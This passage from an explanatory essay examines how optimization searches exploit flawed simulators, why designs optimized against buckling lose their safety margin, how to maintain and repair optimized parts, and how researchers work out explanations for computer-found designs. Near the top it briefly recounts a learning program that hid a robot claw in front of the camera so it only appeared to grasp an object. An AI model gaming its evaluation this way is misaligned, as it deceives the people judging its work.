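where m is the average of the true values, τ is their standard deviation, and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose 100 antennas have an average gain of 5 decibels, and both τ and σ are 1 decibel. The winner will score about 8.5 decibels on average, and the formula reduces this to 6.8, which is what the engineer should expect. The adjustment needs no new measurements, but the engineer has to know τ and σ. If σ is the same for every candidate, the adjustment doesn't change which one wins. If a surrogate model is less accurate for unusual designs, it lowers their high scores more, and a familiar design may win instead.

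### Flaws in the simulator

Running the same simulator again usually returns the same score, with the same error, so a fresh evaluation has to come from somewhere else.

Many of the best-known stories of searches exploiting a flawed test come from games and simulated robots. In one that Dharna and colleagues retell, people watched a robotic claw on a screen and judged whether it had grasped an object. The program learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. Engineering has clear cases too. Topology optimization can produce checkerboard patterns whose stiffness exists only in the simulation, and JPL had circuits that worked in simulation but failed on a chip.

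In *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames*, Ferrari and Sigmund (2025) had a program design a column from 1,504 possible bars, using a quarter of the available material. The program made the column as stiff as possible while keeping its predicted buckling load above a set level. Buckling is the sudden sideways bending of a thin part under compression. The prediction came from a linear analysis, which assumes that the column barely changes shape before it buckles.

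Ferrari and Sigmund then tested the finished designs in a nonlinear simulation that followed the changing shape, and added a sideways force of 0.1 percent of the main load:

| Required buckling load | Predicted buckling load, as a multiple of the design load | Load reached in the nonlinear simulation, as a share of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 108% |
| Same as the starting design | 6.9 | 90% |
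| Twice the starting design | 13.9 | 88% |

The buckling requirement made the column much stronger. But the higher the required strength, the further the column fell short of its predicted strength. In the last design, bars at the foot moved out of line and the column suddenly collapsed. Nobody built these columns, so the results compare a simple simulation with a better one.

Checking a design in a second simulator helps only if that simulator has different flaws. Ferrari and Sigmund show that one common formula for strain makes a plain column appear to lose strength after it buckles, when it should gain a little. Using smaller elements doesn't remove the error, because it is in the formula. An engineer who got the same answer with smaller elements, or with another company's software that used the same formula, would be falsely reassured.

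Better simulators also take longer to run. Simulating how a structure buckles is usually too slow to repeat at every step of a large search, so engineers often simulate buckling only in the finished design. If this reveals a fault, they have to start the search again to correct it.

### Structures with no margin left

The columns' sensitivity to a tiny sideways force is typical of structures optimized against buckling. Under compression, a square tube with thin, flat walls can bow sideways as a whole, or its walls can wrinkle. Making the tube 10 percent wider with the same amount of metal raises the bowing load by 21 percent, but it also thins the walls and lowers the wrinkling load by 32 percent. Since the tube fails at the lower of the two loads, a search for the strongest tube stops where they are equal.

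Neither kind of buckling is very dangerous alone, because a slender column and a flat plate can both carry a little more load after they buckle. But when the two occur together, each makes the other worse, because bowing puts extra compression on one wall, which wrinkles and becomes less stiff, so the tube bows further. Hutchinson and Koiter, in *Postbuckling Theory*, hoped that research on this interaction would end the "naive approach to optimal design" of making the two buckling stresses equal.

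Optimizing a structure over more variables can make more kinds of buckling occur at the same load. Triantafyllidis and Peek (1992) write in *On Stability and the Worst Imperfection Shape in Solids* that this can make the structure extremely sensitive to the shape of its imperfections.

The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter worked out how much strength an imperfection costs in a 1945 thesis, later translated as *The Stability of Elastic Equilibrium*. J. M. T. Thompson and Giles Hunt developed a version for structures described by a finite number of variables. For a structure that weakens when it buckles to one side and strengthens when it buckles to the other, the load P it can carry is roughly

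P / P_c = 1 − Δ/x − a x

Here P_c is the buckling load of the perfect structure, Δ is the size of the imperfection, x is how far the structure has buckled, and a is how quickly the perfect structure loses strength as it buckles. The load is greatest when x = √(Δ/a), where

P_max / P_c = 1 − 2√(aΔ)

If the structure weakens equally on both sides, b x² replaces a x, and the loss is proportional to Δ^(2/3). Hutchinson and Koiter combine the constants into a single number c:

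- **Weaker on one side:** loss = (cΔ)^(1/2)
- **Weaker on both sides:** loss = (cΔ)^(2/3)

With c = 1, an imperfection of 1 percent reduces strength by 10 percent in the first case and 4.6 percent in the second. With c = 4, the reductions are 20 and 12 percent. In thin shells, engineers often measure imperfections against the wall thickness, so a 1 percent imperfection in a 1-millimeter wall is only a hundredth of a millimeter. More precise manufacturing reduces the loss of strength less than proportionally. In the first case, imperfections must be a quarter of the size to halve the loss.

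Experiments support the theory. Hutchinson and Koiter describe tests in which John Roorda loaded a two-bar frame slightly off center, and its strength fell almost exactly as predicted. Hunt later worked with Butler, Lillico and colleagues to test five aluminum panels that engineers had designed with an optimization program based on linear buckling theory. The team compressed each panel until it collapsed, and *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels* reports that different kinds of buckling interacted significantly in all five.

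The formulas apply to small imperfections with the same shape as the buckling. A real dent can behave less predictably. In *The Origin of Imperfection Sensitivity in the Buckling of Cylindrical Shells*, Yang and Schneider (2026) simulated a thin cylinder with one dent as deep as its wall was thick. They compressed it by half the amount that should buckle a perfect cylinder. It buckled when the dent's size was between 0.82 and 0.99 times half the wavelength of classical buckling, but not when the dent was smaller or larger. An engineer who tests a design only with the largest dent the factory allows could therefore miss the worst one.

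### What a safer structure costs

Ferrari and Sigmund repeated their search with limits on how the column could behave just after buckling. The new column reached 108 percent of its predicted load, and that prediction was nearly twice the one for the strongest column in the table. But the new column was less stiff in normal use. Its compliance was 20.5 percent higher than that of the column with no buckling requirement, and for a version with rigid joints, the increase was 37.4 percent.

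The objective can also include random imperfections. Liu, Xiao and Cirak (2025), in *Bayesian buckling load optimisation for structures with geometric uncertainties*, optimized a dome made of bars by maximizing

w × (average buckling load) − (1 − w) × (standard deviation of the buckling load)

with both quantities scaled to comparable sizes. Compared with a dome optimized only for its average, the new dome had 51 percent less variation but a 35 percent lower average load.

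That could be a bad trade. If the first dome's average load is 100 and its standard deviation is 10, a copy three standard deviations below average carries 70, while the equivalent copy of the second dome carries about 50. By this measure, the second dome is safer only if the first one's standard deviation is above about 23. Maximizing the load that the worst copies can carry would serve the engineer's aim more directly.

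Every random imperfection needs its own nonlinear simulation, so testing 100 candidates with 128 imperfections each would take 12,800 simulations. Liu and colleagues reduce the work by spreading their samples evenly and using a method that calculates the buckling point directly.

### Robust only to what was expected

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle argue that optimized systems withstand the disturbances their designers planned for but are extremely sensitive to design flaws and unexpected disturbances.

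One example is a model forest on a 32 × 32 grid, where each square holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it. The goal is to maximize the average share of the grid that still holds trees afterward. With trees planted at random, that share falls once about 59 percent of the squares are full, because a single connected cluster then stretches across the forest. An optimized forest has compact patches of trees separated by firebreaks, and trees can still cover more than 90 percent of the grid after the fire.

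The best patches are small where sparks are common and large where they are rare. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, calculate how large they should be. For patches of area s in a place where sparks land with probability p per unit area, the expected loss per unit area is

p s + k/√s

The first term is the fire damage, and the second is the space firebreaks take up, where k is a constant. The loss is smallest when s = (k/2p)^(2/3), so where sparks are eight times as rare, the patches should be four times as large. If the sparks later move to that part of the forest, fires there will be four times as large as in the area the designer protected. A single tree growing in a firebreak can also let a fire through. A random forest has no such weak points, although it performs much worse on average.

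Newman and colleagues suggest giving large fires extra weight in the objective. In a larger forest, this eliminated fires that burn everything and reduced the average yield from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with a stronger aversion to risk. They expect the resulting smaller patches to also help when firebreaks are broken or the pattern of sparks changes, but they did not test this. The structural examples suggest that robustness can reduce performance far more than in this forest.

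Much of the criticism concerns a different claim, that optimization explains why the sizes of many disasters follow a power law, in which frequency falls as a fixed power of size. According to *Re-inventing Willis*, Carlson and Doyle had to assume three other power laws to derive theirs. Newman and colleagues found that when the size of a fire doubles, its frequency falls by a factor of 2.8 in the model but only 1.4 in real forests. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) objects that complex systems rarely have a single designer who optimizes the whole.

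These objections matter less for a bracket or a filter, which often has one objective function and whose fragility doesn't depend on a power law. Carlson and Doyle say that the forest model does not realistically represent any specific system. The model is better evidence that this kind of fragility can arise than that any given product has it.

For a bracket, the usual remedy is to add load cases to the optimization. Each one requires solving the equations one more time at every step, and usually makes the part heavier or less stiff under its main loads. Optical designers face similar tradeoffs when they account for etching errors.

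### Failures in service

Investigators do not seem to have traced any widely known accident or recall to a shape found by a search. The failures described above happened in simulations and laboratories.

In 1991 the concrete base of Norway's Sleipner A gas platform, a conventional design, sank during a test. The engineers' computer model had underestimated the shear stress in some walls by about 47 percent, so the walls were too weak. The fault was in the design, and careful construction could not have prevented the accident. An optimization search did not cause the error, but a program set to use less concrete would have tended to thin those same walls.

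A light airplane crashed in Gloucestershire, England, in March 2025. British investigators found that a 3D-printed plastic elbow in the engine's air intake had softened and collapsed. The elbow had an ordinary shape, and the fault was in its material. Samples of the plastic softened at about 53 °C, while the owner had expected it to withstand 105 °C.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that optimized parts are safe. Accident reports and recall notices often omit how engineers arrived at a part's shape, and companies can deal with failures privately. Many of the parts are also one-offs or come from short production runs. Even if 60 parts had all served without failing, engineers could be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 5 percent of such parts would fail in similar service. Still, the record suggests that these parts have not caused many conspicuous accidents.

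Investigators may also put some failures in the wrong category. If sound copies of a part break under the loads it was meant to carry, the design is at fault. If only copies with a pore or the wrong alloy break, investigators will probably blame the material or the printing and report a manufacturing defect. But the design may have contributed, because optimization can leave a part so little margin that it breaks from a pore a conventional part would survive.

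## Maintaining, repairing and changing a design nobody can explain

Mechanics, rather than accident investigators, deal with most damaged parts. A mechanic who finds a dent or crack during an inspection has to decide whether the part can stay in service. Later, someone may want to make the part from another alloy or fit it to a different model.

Maintaining, repairing and changing a part is easier with a design rationale. Suppose an engineer knows that a rib is there to stop vibration. The engineer can then judge that a shallow scratch on it does little harm, that a repair has to restore its stiffness, and that a new alloy has to be about as stiff. Anyone altering the part has to leave the rib alone or stop the vibration some other way. If the part starts to rattle, the engineer can check the rib first.

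Engineers can sometimes change a design without knowing the reasons for its shape. If a program shaped an aluminum bracket to get the most stiffness from a fixed volume of metal, the best shape hardly depends on the metal, because a stiffer metal reduces every displacement in about the same proportion. The same bracket in titanium would be about 1.65 times as stiff and as heavy, and an engineer would only have to recheck its strength, fatigue life and expansion with heat. But replacing the silicon in a wavelength demultiplexer would change the timing of the light along every path, so a program would have to search for a new design.

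### A crack in a bracket

For a conventional airplane part, the mechanic looks up the damage in a structural repair manual, which sets limits for each zone. According to Duncan Aviation, which services business jets, the manual for the Citation 560XL once let mechanics polish out skin damage no more than 0.002 inches (0.05 millimeters) deep. A revised version lets them grind away up to 10 percent of the skin's thickness and make patch repairs of up to 2 inches.

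*TM 1-1520-240-BD*, a US Army manual for the Chinook helicopter, tells mechanics to measure the depth and length of each damaged spot and the distance between spots. They compare these measurements with the limits for that zone, then try to picture how a badly bent member would affect the structure around it. Mechanics can do this without knowing why the limits differ between zones, but the engineers who set the limits needed to know.

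Suppose a mechanic finds a nick in one strut of an optimized bracket with 12 struts. The strut is round and 8 millimeters thick. Grinding the nick smooth would take 0.8 millimeters off one side, which is only 5 percent of the cross-section. But the remaining metal would be slightly off the line of the load, so the strut would bend as well as stretch, and its highest stress would rise by about 25 percent. If the stress was 60 percent of the limit before the repair, it would rise to 75 percent and the strut would still be sound, but if it was 90 percent, the strut would be overloaded.

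The mechanic can't tell which from the strut's appearance. An optimizer removes metal from lightly loaded places, so it is safest to assume that every strut matters under some load. But engineers optimize many spacecraft brackets for stiffness, and these may be stronger than they need to be.

A crack is more serious because it can grow, so a cautious engineer would treat a cracked strut as already broken. The simulations that engineers can use for approval, which remove one strut at a time and test the bracket under every load, would also produce a zone map. If the bracket fails a requirement without a certain strut, any crack in that strut means replacing the bracket. If it passes, a small crack might be acceptable until the next inspection, as long as it is far from any joint through which it could spread.

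The map would be as useful to a mechanic as the one in a repair manual, even though nobody has explained the bracket. But it depends on a complete list of loads. If the list omitted the astronaut's kick, for example, the map could mark the strut that resists kicks as expendable.

Measurements from when the part was new also help. A bracket's natural frequency varies with the square root of its stiffness, so a hidden crack that lowers the stiffness by 10 percent lowers the frequency by about 5 percent. An engineer can detect this drop by tapping the bracket, if someone recorded the original frequency.

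### Maintenance instructions and printed repairs

Section 25.1529 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Instructions for Continued Airworthiness*, requires a company seeking approval of a large airplane to prepare maintenance instructions that the FAA accepts. The company can finish them after the design is approved, but no later than the first delivery or the first standard certificate of airworthiness, whichever comes later. *Appendix H to Part 25* extends the instructions to engines, propellers and other equipment, and requires troubleshooting information, such as likely malfunctions and how to recognize them. A manufacturer can supply all this for a bracket without explaining why it has the shape it does.

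The Aerospace Industries Association's guide *Considerations for the Use of Additive Manufacturing in the MRO Space* (2025) explains that repair shops and airlines typically have no access to the manufacturer's designs. In one of its examples, a pump housing fails and nobody sells the cast part any more. The shop measures several old housings to work out the dimensions and tolerances, identifies the metal, and prints a copy in a material at least as good.

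A shop can copy every feature of a part without knowing what any of them is for. Copying a one-off part is harder, because the shop can't tell from a single specimen which dimensions the manufacturer controlled tightly. Measuring the parts it fits against can help.

The evidence a shop needs depends on what would happen if the part failed. For a tray-table bracket, the shop can assemble its own evidence for the airline to accept. If a failure could prevent a safe landing or make it harder for the crew to handle other problems, the FAA requires drawings, material and process data, inspection methods and test results. The FAA's *N 8900.391* warns that using a printing method that industry standards don't cover could turn a minor repair into a major one, which needs FAA-approved data.

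According to AIA, regulators have published no specific guidance on using 3D printing to repair airframes or engines. Repairing a printed part is another problem, because the heat of welding changes the metal. AIA says research is still needed on whether welders can repair such parts. There is little experience to draw on, since most airplanes in service in 2025 had no printed metal parts from their manufacturers.

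### Replacing, regenerating or repairing the part

A maintainer who can't explain a damaged part can replace it with a copy, run the search again, or repair the part and test it. These options depend on different records:

| Record | Replace with a copy | Run the search again | Repair and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final shape | Essential | Useful for comparison | Essential |
| Load cases | Needed if the material or process changes | Essential | Essential |
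| Objective function and limits | Not needed | Essential | Not needed |
| Software version and settings | Needed only to open the files | Needed to get a similar shape | Needed only to open the files |
| Material data | Essential | Essential | Essential, including for repaired metal |
| Printer settings | Essential for a printed part | Useful as a starting point | Needed if the repair adds printed metal |

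Replacing a part is usually simplest, but a printed part cannot be reproduced from its shape file alone. ASM International (2021) explains that important printer settings may depend on the part's shape, its orientation in the machine and proprietary processing. OpenStax, a publisher of free textbooks, says that identical parts are hard to print on different machines. A company that has lost the settings may therefore have to qualify the process again. Replacement can also become impossible when a design depends on a product that is no longer made, as happened with Thompson's circuit after Xilinx withdrew the XC6200 chips.

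Running the search again makes most sense when the requirements have changed, as they did for NASA's ST5 antenna. Divergent's *Rapid and Innovative R&D* reports that the Czinger team redesigned the 21C's front and rear frames and suspension in three months when it widened the car from 1,850 to 2,050 millimeters. Davies's *Digitise and dematerialise* reports Divergent's claim that a major revision takes it three weeks, compared with 12 months for a company that has to make new molds and stamping tools. These are the company's own figures, and they don't cover repairs to cars already on the road.

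Rerunning the search with a slightly different load or a new software version can lead to a different local optimum, with different struts, rather than the old part with one small change. The old part's tests and damage limits then no longer apply, and an airline may have to stock both versions. Freezing most of the old shape and letting the program change only one region would limit the problem. 3D Adept, a trade publication, warns that starting complex designs from scratch can limit the technical knowledge a company builds up.

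An engineer repairing a part needs its load cases to decide how to test it, but does not need the program that designed it. A proof test shows that the repaired part can carry a load once. To learn about its fatigue life, engineers normally test a copy until it breaks. If no copy exists, they have to rely on calculations and frequent inspections.

Engineers usually include a safety margin in the requirements, which leaves some room for repairs. Czinger's president says nobody could remove even a gram from one of the company's structures, but if that were true, a mechanic couldn't grind out a scratch.

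### Keeping the files for 30 years

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether engineers can still rerun an optimization after 30 years. The best evidence comes from the aerospace industry's experience with ordinary design files. LOTAR International (2025), an archiving project whose participants include Airbus and Boeing, says 80 years can pass between an airplane's initial design and the retirement of the last one delivered.

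A presentation by LOTAR International (2013) puts the life of a computer-aided design system at 10 years and the time between versions at six months. At those rates, a bracket designed in 2026 will have outlasted three systems and about 60 versions by 2056. Storage technology also changes about every 10 years, according to LOTAR International's *Why LOTAR?*.

The project has published standards for storing three-dimensional shapes in a form that different programs can read, but it has made much less progress with simulations. Joseph Draper, a structural engineer at Boeing, wrote in a conference abstract for NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, that companies need to keep data reusable for 30 years or more and record how the models and results relate to one another.

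LOTAR launched a group to work on this in December 2014. One of its first goals was to preserve the models and internal loads that engineers need to analyze structural repairs. But LOTAR International's *LOTAR EAS* lists the group as inactive, with no ballot dates for its three planned standards. LOTAR International's *LOTAR Project Report 2023* (2023) said the project wanted to revive the group the following year. At the end of 2025, its leaders had only started thinking about a revival.

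A future engineer will probably be able to open the file that holds an optimized bracket's shape, but may not be able to rerun the calculation that produced it. A plain written record of the forces, supports, material properties, volume limit and filter radius would reduce that risk, and it may fit on a few pages. The program can also be short enough to print, like the 99-line Matlab code. Commercial generative design is harder to preserve, because the software often runs on the vendor's computers and the vendor decides when to change it.

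### Cars and collision repair

Insurers have a direct interest in whether a workshop can replace part of a large structure. RCAR's *Design and Repairability Guide* (2025), written by insurers' research centers, asks car makers to publish repair methods when a model goes on sale and supply parts for at least ten years after production ends. It also asks them to provide suitable places to cut out commonly damaged panels.

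Divergent and Czinger do not seem to have published instructions for replacing a section of a printed frame after a crash, though the construction might allow it. In SAE's *Additive Manufacturing Special Report* (2023), Lukas Czinger describes an Aston Martin rear frame made from 16 large printed parts. Automotive Engineering (2023) reports that the 21C's components are mainly joined with adhesive, so a workshop would have to separate glued joints without damaging the neighboring pieces. *Thermal Elements For Disassembly Of Node-based Adhesively Bonded Structures* (Lakshman, 2022), a Divergent patent application, proposes heating elements for this, but it doesn't show that the company uses them. Replacing the whole frame may be easier for a $2 million car, since Czinger also told SAE that a printer can make a large rear frame in 12 to 16 hours.

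There is much better evidence on Tesla's large aluminum castings. A search didn't necessarily shape them, but they raise the same problem, because one piece does the work of many. Tesla's *Cast Rear Node Repair Guidelines (Vehicles Built Through October 12, 2022)* divides a casting into colored zones:

- **Green:** A workshop may weld damage up to 50 millimeters long.
- **Orange:** It may weld a crack up to 30 millimeters long, but must also glue on reinforcement plates.
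- **Red:** It must replace the casting.

The workshop must contact Tesla about longer damage in the green and orange zones. Tesla's *Structural Repair Guidelines* also forbid pulling a bent body back into shape, because this can damage joints in "seemingly unrelated parts of the body structure". The workshop can follow these rules without knowing why one zone is green and another red. RCAR would like manufacturers to also provide crack tests and replacement criteria for castings with no visible damage.

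Thatcham Research, a British center that studies car repair for insurers, compared the cost of repairing the Tesla Model Y, which has a large rear casting, and the Model 3, which has a steel structure instead. Collision Repair Mag's *Mega Casting* reports that the Model Y suffered no structural damage in a 15 km/h impact but needed a whole new casting after one at 25 km/h. According to Euroguss (2025), partial replacement cost an average of £2,167 less on the Model Y than on the Model 3, and full replacement cost £519 less. Tesla sells replaceable rail ends for £31 each, and Thatcham's Darren Bright says repair has to be part of the casting's design. AZT Automotive, the insurer Allianz's technical center, also expects large castings to have little effect on insurance costs, as long as they stay clear of the car's outer areas and repair methods and qualified workshops exist.

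The Autopian's *How Ford Is Copying Tesla's Homework* describes castings in Ford's new electric pickup with lines that show a workshop where to cut out a damaged section and glue in a new one. Ford's engineers had to make the truck repairable after crashes at specified speeds. An engineer could give an optimizer a similar constraint by requiring a plain, solid section on either side of a cut line. The part might be slightly heavier, but at least that feature would have a recorded reason.

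### Finding faults in chips

Engineers usually work around the faults in a finished chip instead of repairing it. Many memories have spare rows that can replace faulty ones, and a manufacturer can switch off a bad processor core and sell the chip as a cheaper model. Software can sometimes avoid an operation that produces wrong results. If none of this works, a technician replaces the chip or the whole board.

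Manufacturers still need to locate faults so they can correct the design or the process. In a digital chip, engineers usually connect the storage cells into long chains, which lets them load a test pattern, run the chip briefly and read out the result. Software simulates possible faults and lists those that would produce the wrong outputs observed. Engineers then use the layout file to find each suspect wire and examine that place for damage, heat or faint light.

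This should work just as well on a chip that AlphaChip laid out. Even if nobody knows why a memory is in a particular corner, the netlist records what it connects to, and moving it doesn't change what it does.

A pixelated radio filter has no separate components to test. An engineer could measure its scattering parameters and compare them with simulations that each include one faulty square. One of the USC layouts has 165 squares, so at about 80 seconds per simulation, simulating one type of fault in every square would take less than four hours. But several faults might produce nearly the same response, in which case the comparison wouldn't identify the faulty square. Scanning the electric field, as the Chalmers team did above its circuit board, could rule out some of the possibilities, although the features on a chip are much smaller.

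Neither kind of simulation would help with Thompson's tone detector, which never worked in a simulator. An engineer would have to experiment on the faulty chip itself, perhaps by clamping its cells one at a time as Thompson did.

### Conventional equipment without a rationale

Maintainers also manage to look after much conventional equipment whose design rationale has been lost. AIA's guide describes reverse engineering as a common way to replace parts when a shop lacks the original data. Duncan Aviation used to replace damaged Citation skins because a new skin was cheaper and quicker than an engineered repair, even though the manufacturer's engineers could presumably have explained the design. It may likewise be cheaper to regenerate an optimized part than to work out why it was designed that way.

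This argument works well for cheap parts whose failure would do little harm. If a program can design a new bracket in an hour, there is little point in spending days working out why the old one is shaped as it is. The argument is weaker for a part whose failure could bring down an airplane, because a new shape needs new evidence of safety, and gathering that evidence can take far longer than finding the shape.

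A conventional part also keeps some clues to its purpose after its records are lost. An engineer can reasonably guess what a rib between two bolt holes does, but can guess much less from a patch of pixels. Losing the inputs to a search is therefore likely to do more harm than losing the notes on a conventional part. The load cases are probably the most important inputs to keep for a bracket, because engineers need them to set damage limits, test a repair or run the search again.

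## Working out the explanation afterward

Engineers can sometimes work out the reasons for a design by studying it afterward. Thompson and Layzell explained most of the tone-detecting circuit within three years, but researchers have so far found only fragments of an explanation for the pixelated radio chips.

Nobody seems to have counted how often attempts to explain these designs afterward succeed. One of the fullest records comes from the physicist Mario Krenn, who has used computers to design experiments since 2014. In the University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (2026), he says that understanding the computer's solutions often took days or weeks, "if we understood them at all".

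### An experiment that seemed impossible

Krenn's first program assembled virtual experiments from the lasers, beam splitters and other parts in a quantum-optics laboratory. It searched for arrangements that entangle photons, the particles of light, so that they share a single quantum state. As Krenn told Dharna and colleagues, the program could use two crystals that each produce a pair of photons. The photons in a pair could match in three ways, as if both were red, both green or both blue. Krenn therefore expected two pairs to have at most 3 × 3 = 9 joint states, but a week later the program had found an experiment with ten.

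Krenn and Anton Zeilinger, then Krenn's supervisor, needed a few days to work out why the design worked. Krenn had assumed each crystal would produce one pair of photons. In the program's design, either the first crystal produces all the photons or the second one does, and the photons' paths overlap so nothing shows which crystal they came from. The two possibilities combine quantum mechanically, which gives the photons one more property to share. The physicist Leonard Mandel had used a similar technique in the early 1990s, but nobody had applied it to this kind of entanglement.

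The explanation proved more useful than the experiment. It let the team design similar experiments by hand. They also noticed that the number of ways to combine one, two, three and four photon sources was 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. An online encyclopedia of number sequences listed the same numbers under graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines, as the number of ways to sort all the lines between 2, 4, 6 or 8 points into complete pairings. For four points, the only way is to pair AB with CD, AC with BD, and AD with BC. Physicists can now turn some questions about photons into questions about graphs, and several groups have confirmed the resulting predictions in the laboratory.

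Krenn's later software searched over such graphs. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes one of its designs, which entangles two photons that have never met. The design looked nothing like Zeilinger's 1993 design for the same task, and Krenn "was convinced that it must be wrong". A separate mathematical analysis showed that it would work, and in 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma of Nanjing University built it successfully.

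### Gravitational-wave detectors

The LIGO observatory detects gravitational waves, ripples in space from events such as colliding black holes, by comparing laser light from two 4-kilometer arms. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a computer search for better detector layouts. The program starts with a grid of mirrors and beam splitters and adjusts how much light each one lets through. Making a mirror fully transparent is equivalent to removing it, so the program can remove parts gradually, much as topology optimization removes metal.

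The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours. The paper counts 50 designs that beat an optimized version of Voyager, a proposed LIGO upgrade, in simulation, although its breakdown by type adds up to 59. It explains three of them in detail. It doesn't say how many others the team tried to explain, so we can't calculate a success rate. But *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, reports that many of the techniques in the designs are still "completely alien" to the researchers.

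To explain a design, the team first simplified it. They tried making each mirror as transparent or as reflective as possible, and kept the change if the detector's sensitivity hardly fell. They deleted unnecessary spaces, replaced groups of mirrors that only delayed the light with single mirrors, and optimized what was left.

The team could then switch off one physical effect in the simulation to see what it did. A design for detecting exploding stars contains a pair of 10-gram mirrors, light enough for the laser beam to push. The team simulated the design again with infinitely heavy mirrors. The comparison showed that the moving mirrors amplify the signal about 1,000 times while adding little noise. The team recognized this as a new version of a known effect called an optical spring.

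Most of the designs examined also send laser light into each arm separately instead of splitting one beam at the corner. One needs two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager needs a single 152-watt laser. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that a design with an extra 3-kilometer loop for the light took months to understand. It probably relies on a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists worked out decades ago but nobody had pursued experimentally. The detectors exist only in simulation, so neither the designs nor their explanations have been tested experimentally.

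### Rules shared by many good designs

A single optimal design gives little sign of which features made it good. Deb and Srinivasan (2006), in *Innovization*, propose finding many optimal designs and looking for what they have in common.

One of their examples is a brake that stops a rotating shaft by pressing ring-shaped discs together. The designer chooses the discs' inner and outer radius, their thickness, the force on them and the number of friction surfaces. The brake should be light and stop the shaft quickly, but these goals conflict. An evolutionary algorithm therefore searches for every design that can't be made lighter without increasing the stopping time. The results ranged from a 0.47-kilogram brake that stops the shaft in 11.8 seconds to a 2.09-kilogram one that takes 3.4 seconds.

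Plotting these designs revealed several rules:

- Every design uses the thinnest discs allowed and the greatest force allowed.
- Faster brakes have more friction surfaces, from three up to nine.
- The outer radius is exactly 20 millimeters larger than the inner one, the minimum allowed, until the inner radius reaches its own limit of 80 millimeters.
- Below that limit, the stopping time T multiplied by the total braking area S is constant.

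An engineer could easily explain the first rule, though Deb and Srinivasan call it far from intuitive. Thicker discs add mass but don't increase friction, which can be raised without extra mass by applying more force.

The last rule takes some algebra. A ring 20 millimeters wide with average radius r has an area of 40πr, so Z friction surfaces have a total area S = 40πrZ. The braking torque is roughly μFrZ, where μ is the coefficient of friction and F is the force. The stopping time is the shaft's angular momentum L divided by the torque, so

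T × S ≈ (L / μFrZ) × 40πrZ = 40πL / μF

The radius and the number of surfaces cancel, leaving only quantities that are the same for every design. With the paper's values, the constant is about 362,000 mm²·s, and the lightest brake gives about 355,000. (Deb and Srinivasan print 308,106, which doesn't match their table.) Once the inner radius reaches its limit, the rings get wider and the terms no longer cancel, and the fastest brake gives about 540,000.

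Once the search has found the pattern, a person can explain it and say when it will fail. Designers can also use the results to choose a brake without running another search. For a brake that stops within 5 seconds, the results give seven friction surfaces and a mass of 0.964 kilograms.

Later programs look for rules automatically. *An Interactive Knowledge-based Multi-objective Evolutionary Algorithm Framework for Practical Optimization Problems* (2022) describes the simplest kind as power laws, such as xᵢ × xⱼᵇ = c. Taking logarithms turns such a rule into a straight line, which is easy to fit. But the method works best when each variable means something to an engineer, because a rule connecting two of the thousands of pixels in an optical device would explain very little.

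### Finding the regions that matter

Researchers who study pixelated devices often compare whole patterns instead. Pira and colleagues studied why some of their mode-combining devices worked over a much wider range of wavelengths than others. They designed 329 devices and trained a neural network to distinguish 110 with narrow ranges from 111 with wide ones. They then used LIME, which divides each image into about 100 patches, hides different combinations of them 1,000 times, and estimates how much each patch affects the network's output.

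The maps suggested that gaps and small features were typical of the narrow-range devices. Simulations supported this, showing light leaking through the gaps at wavelengths away from the target. The researchers then removed some of these features from one device by hand. Its ranges for the two modes grew from 84 and 76 nanometers to more than 200. But transmission at the target wavelength fell from 87 to 83 percent for one mode and from 87 to 77 percent for the other.

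Pira and colleagues then started new searches from a plain V shape with no gaps. All 20 resulting devices had ranges above 200 nanometers for both modes, compared with 7 of the original 329. Even the worst of the 20 transmitted 91 percent of one mode and 83 percent of the other, so the wider range did not come with lower transmission. These results are strong evidence that the study led to better designs, at least in simulation. They are weaker evidence for the explanation, because the researchers do not report trying other simple starting shapes, and the V may help for some other reason.

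*Interpretable Geometry Sensitivity for Inverse Design of Integrated Photonics* tests its map of pixel scores on real chips. The researchers trained a neural network on 2,200 wavelength splitters and scored each pixel of a design using a method called Integrated Gradients. The method gradually changes a baseline image into the finished design, averages the slope of the network's output with respect to each pixel along the way, and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change.

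The researchers then filled in equal areas, each about 0.03 square micrometers, in three regions with high scores and one with a low score. They simulated and manufactured each altered device. At 1,550 nanometers, the extra losses were:

| Altered region | Simulated | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Low score | 0.13 dB | 0.32 dB |
| High score, region 1 | 0.49 dB | 0.27 dB |
| High score, region 2 | 1.47 dB | 3.65 dB |
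| High score, region 3 | 0.35 dB | 2.34 dB |

According to the paper, the measurements preserved the simulated ranking, but at this wavelength they did so only partly. Region 2 was the most sensitive in both simulation and measurement, while region 1 came second in simulation and last on the chip. At 1,310 nanometers the two rankings agreed, with region 1 the most sensitive. The map seems good at finding where damage would do the most harm, which is useful to an inspector, but it is less reliable for ranking the other regions.

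### Knowing where and knowing why

A sensitivity map can be correct and still leave the mechanism unknown. Suppose a device has two patches, a and b, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. One version transmits a fraction a × b of the light, so it needs both patches. Another transmits (a + b)/2, so each patch contributes half. Starting from an empty baseline, Integrated Gradients gives both patches a score of ½ in both versions. The maps are identical, but removing one patch blocks all the light in the first version and only half in the second.

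The study that mapped the splitter also simulated the light in the altered devices. Damage to regions 1 and 2 mostly weakened the light at the exit, while damage to region 3 also disturbed its pattern. The study identified one sensitive area as a hub where the light divides. These findings begin to break the device down by function, but they don't explain how the hub's shape sends each wavelength to the correct exit.

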